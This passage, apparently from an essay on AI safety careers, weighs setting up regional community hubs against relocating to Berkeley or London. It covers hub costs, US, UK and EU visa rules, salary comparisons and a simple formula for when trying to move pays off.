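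The post similarly argues that founders might start organisations at home if they had peers there. It also suggests that a field concentrated in a few places is prone to groupthink, and that debate between the British and Bay Area communities, which have different priorities, has improved both. But new cities will not necessarily add new views, because many local courses use reading lists from the existing hubs, and the groups in Singapore, Cape Town and Brazil all took money from large funders in the field. The Ibadan organiser's work on Nigerian languages is a better example of what another place can contribute.

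The same post lists four objections. The first is that people able to set up a good hub are scarce and could do something else of great value. The three cases support the claim that they are scarce. Plueckebaum had a post at Oxford, Condor lost a leader shortly before a camp, and Hyams combines two jobs. But how much is lost when someone sets up a hub depends on what else she could do. Someone who cannot leave Cape Town is not giving up a job in Berkeley, so this objection is much weaker for her than for someone who would move from London to open an office.

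A hub also needs users before it is worth opening, but a local community may struggle to grow without one. Singapore avoided this problem because several people there already worked for safety organisations elsewhere. Cape Town built up its numbers through courses and then brought in fellows. High course attendance does not reliably predict regular use of a hub, since a city where more than 200 people had joined courses could still have a reading group of five. A commenter on the post asked whether hubs should come before or after demand, and thought Boston was long overdue for one but Seattle should wait for more momentum. Waiting for demand is safer for a founder with little money.

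The post's author also concedes that hubs are expensive, but considers money a minor obstacle for AI safety as a whole. Costs depend heavily on what the organisers offer. AI Safety México kept costs down at two hackathon sites by using free university and government venues.

| Activity | Length | Cost per participant |
|---|---|---|
| Two hackathon sites in Mexico | 3 days | About $35 |
| Hackathon site in Bogotá | 3 days | About $104 |
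| Condor Camp in South Africa | 7 days | About $2,540 |
| Research fellowship in Cape Town | 3 months | About $20,500 (budget) |

The Bogotá figure leaves out the organiser's unpaid time, and the Mexican one covers mainly food and logistics. SASH's $336,000 was about 1% of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in that round, but it would not pay for 20 staff. By the field's standards, then, only the community space is cheap, and even that may not find a donor, as happened to the volunteers in East Africa and Cape Town.

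The last objection is that new hubs could weaken the old ones by drawing people away or persuading them not to move. The research on co-location favours having collaborators nearby, in whatever city. In the three cases, people and organisations have moved in both directions. One person Hyams's group helped later became a software engineer at BlueDot and another became a fellow at MATS, and SASH is expanding into London. FAR.AI opened its first office outside the United States in Singapore in July 2026, as it announced in *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore*. The old hubs may still lose some people, but most of the students at Condor Camp and the volunteers in East Africa were unlikely to move to Berkeley, so a group that reaches them draws very few people away from it.

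## Staying compared with relocating

Anyone who could move to a hub has to weigh what she would gain there against the time and money she would spend trying and the chance that she never gets in. That chance has become harder to estimate because the United States changed many of its visa rules in 2025 and 2026.

### Moving to the United States

The H-1B is the main American work visa for researchers with a job offer. The employer applies for it, and an annual cap limits new visas. When applications exceed the cap, the government holds a lottery. Chadha explains in *A US job is no longer enough* (2026) that since February 2026 applicants have had between one and four entries in the lottery, depending on how their salary compares with other salaries in the same occupation and area. If one entry gave an applicant a 15% chance of selection, four would give about 48%.

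A high Berkeley salary does not guarantee four entries in the H-1B draw, because the government compares it with what others in the same job earn nearby. A non-profit that pays juniors less than local technology companies do would give them a poor chance. The draw happens once a year, for jobs starting in October or later, so an unlucky applicant usually has to wait another year. According to Hindustan Times' *H-1B, green card applicants may face potential wage hikes* (2026), the government may raise the minimum salaries before the next draw. A proposal from March would move the entry-level minimum from the 17th percentile of local wages for the occupation to the 34th.

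Universities and many non-profit research organisations can hire outside the cap, so they avoid the draw. This helps in AI safety, where many employers are non-profits, but candidates should ask whether a particular employer qualifies.

Employers may also have to pay $100,000 for a new H-1B petition for a worker outside the United States. President Trump imposed the payment in September 2025 and a year later extended it to September 2027. Business Today's *H 1B $100,000 fee update US approves petitions without payment* (2026) reports that two federal courts have blocked the payment and that the immigration service has begun approving petitions without it. But the government has appealed, and the service will collect the payment if the courts lift their orders. A small non-profit that wants to hire someone from Manila therefore has to consider whether it could pay $100,000.

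The judge in one of these cases found that the agencies had skipped the required rulemaking procedure, according to Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump’s $100,000 fee* (2026). In August 2026, the Department of Homeland Security used that procedure to propose a separate fee of $103,265 for every petition under the cap, in *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026). The proposal relies on a different legal authority, according to Hindustan Times' *$100,000 H-1B visa fee extended by another year* (2026), so a final ruling against the $100,000 payment would not necessarily stop the new fee.

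An established researcher may instead qualify for an O-1, a visa for people of extraordinary ability, which has no cap or lottery. Applicants need evidence such as major awards or widely cited papers, so few beginners can get one.

Nationality can rule out a move. The US State Department's *Suspension of Visa Issuance to Foreign Nationals* (2026) lists 19 countries, including Iran, Myanmar and Sudan, whose citizens cannot get any American visa, with limited exceptions. Citizens of 19 others, including Nigeria, Senegal, Tanzania and Venezuela, cannot get visitor, student, exchange or immigrant visas. Citizens of Turkmenistan, the 39th country, are barred only from immigrant visas. The Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump's Travel Ban and Visa Pause, by Country* confirmed in September 2026 that these restrictions were still in force, although a judge had struck down a separate pause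 on immigrant visas for 75 countries.

If the engineer in Lagos has only a Nigerian passport, the suspension prevents her from getting a visa to study at Berkeley or attend a three-day workshop there, but it does not cover the H-1B or O-1 work visas. An American employer would have to hire her without first meeting her in the United States, and employers in this field are especially reluctant to hire people they don't know. She also could not count on settling in the country, because the suspension covers immigrant visas.

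### Moving to Britain or the European Union

Britain's Global Talent visa is much simpler for people who qualify. The government's guide *Work in the UK as a researcher or academic leader* describes it as a visa for leaders and potential leaders in their fields. Most applicants need an endorsement first. The endorsement usually takes two weeks for someone with an eligible research job, an individual fellowship or an approved research grant, and five weeks for someone who relies on peer review. The visa decision usually takes another three weeks for people applying from abroad.

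| | American H-1B | British Global Talent visa |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies | The employer | The researcher |
| Main charges | Usual filing fees, plus $100,000 for a worker abroad if the courts restore the payment | £766, plus a healthcare surcharge of usually £1,035 a year |
| Waiting time | One draw a year for jobs under the cap | Usually 5 to 8 weeks |
| Minimum salary | Depends on occupation and area | None |
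| Changing jobs | The new employer must file a petition | No need to tell the Home Office |

Five years in Britain costs £5,941 per person in fees and surcharge. The security engineer in Munich would also have to pay for her husband and two children, bringing the total to almost £24,000 at the usual rate, all due when they apply. A shorter visa would cost less at first, but renewing it would cost another £766 per person. Some employers help with the cost. The University of Oxford's *Global Talent visa costs* describes a loan scheme and says departments may reimburse some of the charges.

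The official *Global Talent visa evaluation* found that 80% of the visa holders it surveyed received their endorsement decision within the expected time, and 74% their visa decision. Because the survey covered only successful applicants, it cannot show how often applicants fail. A newcomer with one workshop paper might struggle to persuade reviewers that she is a potential leader. If she couldn't, she would need another route, such as a Skilled Worker visa, which requires a licensed employer and a minimum salary.

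The Global Talent guide lists no excluded nationalities, so this route could suit the engineer in Lagos better than any American route once she has a research record. She should check the rules for her nationality separately before applying for a student visa or another work visa.

The European Union can be easier to move to for someone with an offer from a university or public laboratory. Under EU Directive 2016/801, which applies in every member state except Denmark and Ireland, a researcher from outside the EU needs a hosting agreement with a research organisation. After the project, she can stay at least nine months to look for work or start a business. EU citizens need no visa, so a programmer in Warsaw could move to Paris or Brussels far more easily than to London. But Paris and Brussels have fewer safety employers than London, and the EU's own AI Office has recruited only EU citizens.

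### Moving for a doctorate

A doctorate abroad is another way to relocate, and it may be the best one for someone early in their career because it comes with a supervisor and usually an income. Brian, a co-founder of EA Philippines, asked on an effective altruism forum how Filipinos could enter technical AI safety. His group did not recommend the career at first because it seemed to require a doctorate from a top foreign university, and he knew of no Filipino who had one in computer science. He later found three on LinkedIn who had completed or were pursuing such a degree.

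A commenter told Brian that starting a degree in the United States or Britain makes it easier to get a work visa and a job there afterwards. The advice is several years old, but British rules still support it. According to the government's *Apply for the Global Talent visa*, a full-time doctoral student can switch to that visa after 24 months, without leaving the country or finishing the degree.

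Relocating to the United States has become less certain. Business Standard's *H-1B shock continues* (2026) notes that the $100,000 H-1B payment did not apply to people already in the country on student visas. The newly proposed fee has no such exception and would cover any petition under the cap, so hiring a Berkeley graduate could cost a private company more than $100,000. Another rule would have required many students to apply for more time after four years, although many doctorates take longer. Pabian Law (2026) reports that a court blocked that rule in September, the day before it was due to take effect.

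A student who expects to return home should consider how employers there will judge her degree. The same commenter suggested to Brian that Filipinos who wanted to do safety research at home could take a degree at one of the world's top 30 universities and then seek a professorship in the Philippines. This wouldn't be easy, but professors have permanent posts and can choose their own topics, so a professorship is one of the few long-term safety careers that don't need a local safety organisation.

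### What remains of a hub salary

Salaries in the hubs are much higher than in Manila, but rent, tax and childcare take much of the difference. The table uses invented round numbers for a fairly junior researcher. The Manila column assumes a remote contract worth $46,000 a year after allowing for unpaid holidays, pension and insurance.

| | Berkeley | London | Manila |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $180,000 | $100,000 | $46,000 |
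| Tax | $54,000 | $28,000 | $9,000 |
| Living costs, single person | $60,000 | $42,000 | $18,000 |
| Left over, single person | $66,000 | $30,000 | $19,000 |
| Living costs, couple with one child | $115,000 | $75,000 | $30,000 |
| Left over, couple with one child | $11,000 | −$3,000 | $7,000 |

A single researcher saves the most in Berkeley, by a wide margin. For a family with one income, the difference in savings between Berkeley and Manila is much smaller, and in London the income doesn't cover their expenses. A second salary would change that, and Britain allows the partner of a Global Talent visa holder to work.

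The comparison also depends on finding a remote job. If the researcher in Manila could earn only $20,000 at a local university, she would have almost nothing left after living costs, and moving to either hub would leave her much better off if she were single. Anyone with an actual offer would need to use their own numbers and include flights, the rental deposit and visa charges, which are due before the first salary arrives.

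### When trying to move is worth the time

People often compare life at home with life in a hub, but someone without an offer can choose only whether to try. Let *H* be the number of years in which her work would still matter, *w* the years of work she loses while trying to move, *p* her chance of success, and *m* her yearly output in a hub divided by her yearly output at home. If she stays, she produces *H* years' worth of work. If she tries, she can expect to produce

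(H − w)(1 + p(m − 1))

so trying pays when this is more than *H*. Suppose she has ten useful years left, would lose one year to the attempt, and would produce twice as much in a hub. With a 30% chance of success she can expect 11.7 years' worth of work, which is better than the 10 she would get by staying. With a 10% chance she gets 9.9, so the attempt does not quite pay. If her work will matter for only four years, it fails even with a 30% chance, because 3.9 is less than 4.

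Rearranging the formula gives the lowest chance of success at which trying pays:

p > w / [(H − w)(m − 1)]

The table shows this minimum for an attempt that costs one full year of work.

| Years in which the work matters | Hub output 1.2 times home | 1.5 times | 2 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Never pays | 67% | 33% |
| 10 | 56% | 22% | 11% |
| 20 | 26% | 11% | 5% |

Nobody has measured *m*, the factor by which relocating multiplies a researcher's output, for AI safety. The large differences between mathematicians who emigrated and those who stayed partly reflect who chose to leave and whom foreign universities accepted. The LessWrong team member's guess that working apart would reduce output on routine features by 30–40% implies that working together multiplies it by about 1.4 to 1.7. The guess compares one team in a single room with the same team scattered, so it is too high for someone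 who already has good colleagues nearby.

Relocating usually requires both a job offer and a visa. Suppose an applicant has a 40% chance of a job offer in the Bay Area and two entries in the visa draw, which together give her about a 28% chance of selection. Her chance of moving there that year is about 11%. If she also has a 20% chance of reaching London, her chance of reaching at least one of the two rises to 29%, assuming the outcomes are independent. They aren't fully independent, since a weak reference would hurt her in both places, but applying to two countries still improves her chances.

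A failed applicant can use the same formula to decide whether to try again. With a 30% chance of success, doubled output if she succeeds, and a year lost per attempt, trying again is worthwhile if she has more than about 4.3 useful years left. She should lower her estimate of *p* after each rejection unless she has added a paper or a stronger reference. Losing a visa draw is no reason to lower it, because the result doesn't depend on the quality of her work.

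The best way to improve these odds is to keep doing research while applying. If applications take a quarter of a researcher's time for a year, *w* is 0.25. For someone whose output would double, the minimum chance then falls from 11% to under 3% with ten useful years left, and from 33% to 7% with four.

### Who gains most from moving

Junior researchers without a supervisor have the most to gain from relocating but the worst chance of getting in, while established researchers usually have the least to gain and the best chance. The people and numbers below are invented.

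| | *p* | *m* | *w* | Expected work if *H* = 10 | If *H* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate in Manila with no supervisor | 10% | 3 | 1 | 10.8 | 3.6 |
| Engineer in Kuala Lumpur with a good group and a London collaborator | 20% | 1.3 | 1 | 9.5 | 3.2 |
| Established researcher in Toronto | 70% | 1.2 | 0.25 | 11.1 | 4.3 |

If the graduate believes she has ten years, she should try to relocate despite her poor chances, because she achieves so little where she is. She should try even with only four years if she can apply without losing more than three months' work. The engineer in Kuala Lumpur is better off staying for now, since her group already provides much of what she would look for in a hub. The researcher in Toronto gains in both cases, but by only about one year's work in ten, which a family may reasonably consider too little.

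For all three, the distance to the nearest good group matters as much as the distance to Berkeley. Suppose the graduate finds a supervisor across town and her output at home doubles. Moving to a hub would then multiply her output by 1.5 instead of 3, and a 10% chance of success would no longer justify the attempt. Moving to another city in her own country could also double her output and would not require a visa.

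The benefit of moving also depends on the type of work. Someone developing a new theory of how AI agents form goals will probably gain more from moving than someone testing known attacks on ten models. Empirical researchers gain most from a job that lets them examine a closed or unreleased model. Living in Berkeley does not provide that access, so they should ask whether the job includes it before moving.

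In governance research, moving can reduce a researcher's output because she leaves behind her contacts among officials. If it would, moving would not be worth attempting, however likely the attempt was to succeed. The case for staying is weaker if her government has little influence over AI. The commenter who advised Brian doubted that AI policy in the Philippines was very important, because little AI research happened there. He suggested that Filipinos might instead work in diplomacy to reduce the risk of conflict between the United States and China. Brian thought that being Filipino gave people contacts and an advantage in policy work at home that they would not have elsewhere.

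### Family, health and the risk of losing a visa

The formula counts only research, and most people also care about other things. The father in Warsaw would not give up his share of his child's care for an extra year's worth of papers, and he doesn't need a calculation to justify that. Someone who depends on a particular doctor, or whose parents need help, may have equally good reasons to stay.

Some people in the field think such reasons should count for less. In *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF*, one participant accepted family ties as a good reason to stay, but was puzzled that people who believed AI would bring the most consequential events in history would not move to influence them. Another had lived in the Bay Area, had been very unhappy with its social life, costs, transport and homelessness, and refused to spend what might be their last years that way. A Londoner replied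 that London was better on all four counts.

The argument about stakes is a good reason to consider moving seriously and to accept some inconvenience, but it does not show that a particular person would do more good by moving. An unhappy researcher is likely to work less well and leave sooner, which reduces both *m* and the number of years she benefits from it. Anyone who can get a visa for a visit of several weeks can use it to find out whether she would be happy in a hub before committing to a move.

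The formula also assumes that a person who moves can stay. An H-1B worker who loses her job has to find another sponsor quickly or leave, whereas someone with a Global Talent visa can change jobs or become self-employed. If a researcher has a 10% chance each year of being sent home by a visa problem, she can expect to spend only about six of nine years in the hub. If being there doubles her output, trying to move is then worthwhile only if her chance of success is at least 16%, up from 11%. The damage could be worse, because she may have sold her flat and given up a post at home that she can't get back.

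### What the home country loses and gains

When a researcher leaves, her colleagues lose someone who read their drafts, and students lose a possible supervisor. If her government paid for her education, taxpayers lose part of what they spent. Somebody else can take over in a large department, but one departure can end the group in a city with five people working on AI safety.

If the engineer in Lagos stayed and ran a yearly course, she might bring 0.18 extra people into the field each year, as calculated earlier from the results of similar courses. Over nine years, those recruits would do about 6.5 years of work in total. If she moved instead and doubled her own output, she would add nine years' worth. The two numbers are too uncertain to rank, since the course would produce under two years of work if only 1% of its students got safety positions. But when a talented organiser moves, the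 field can lose a large part of what it gains, though the loss is much smaller if someone else takes over the course.

A researcher who emigrates can still benefit her home country. If she does more to make AI systems safer abroad than she would have at home, people in Nigeria benefit as much as people in California. Migrants also often send money to relatives. The chance to work abroad may encourage more students to learn the subject, and some of them will stay. Her old colleagues can also benefit from her new ones if they keep writing papers together, as research teams seem to have done since 2010.

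She would add to this by returning with experience, contacts and perhaps a degree that helps her get a professorship. People can also combine the two. Cecil Abungu, for example, has studied for a doctorate at Cambridge while working with an African research organisation. *Work in the UK as a researcher or academic leader* confirms that time spent on research abroad counts towards the three years required for settlement in Britain, so someone with a Global Talent visa can do this without delaying settlement.

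Many people who move abroad intending to return do not. A researcher who leaves Lagos for London may, after eight years, have a partner with a career in London, children who have never lived in Lagos, and a salary that no employer at home can match. That risk is a better reason to plan regular work with colleagues at home than to refuse to leave. She could supervise one student in Lagos every year, or ask her employer for a month there each summer. If her work is valuable mainly because she advises her own government, she has much more reason to stay, or to set a date for going back.

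### When moving is impossible

Someone who can never move can still make up for several of the disadvantages, though some take more effort than others. News, computing power and open models are easy to get from almost anywhere. A reference from someone employers trust may take a year or two of online collaboration.

She can also buy some supervision with the money she saves by not moving. The family in Munich would pay almost £24,000 for five years' visas to Britain, or about $31,000 at $1.30 to the pound. If an experienced researcher charged $100 an hour, the same money would buy two hours a week for three years. The engineer could use part of it to bring a collaborator to Munich for a fortnight at the start of a project. People from countries under the American visa suspension can likewise invite a collaborator to their own city, or meet in a third country that admits them both.

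Two hours a week is much less than sitting near someone all day. A good local group can provide much of what is missing, even if nobody in it works on safety. Without such a group, the engineer will probably learn more slowly for her whole career, and nothing she can do online will fully make up for it.

Some of the losses from staying have no substitute. A researcher who stays can't take jobs that require foreign citizenship or use models that a company keeps inside one office. She also won't be present when a laboratory's staff discuss whether to delay a release. They may use a test she published, but she won't be there to argue if they disagree about the result.

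These limits should influence which problems she chooses. She would need much more from the hubs to study unreleased models than to study how models handle harmful requests in Yoruba or to prove what an agent's software can and can't do. Her location is an advantage for the Yoruba project.
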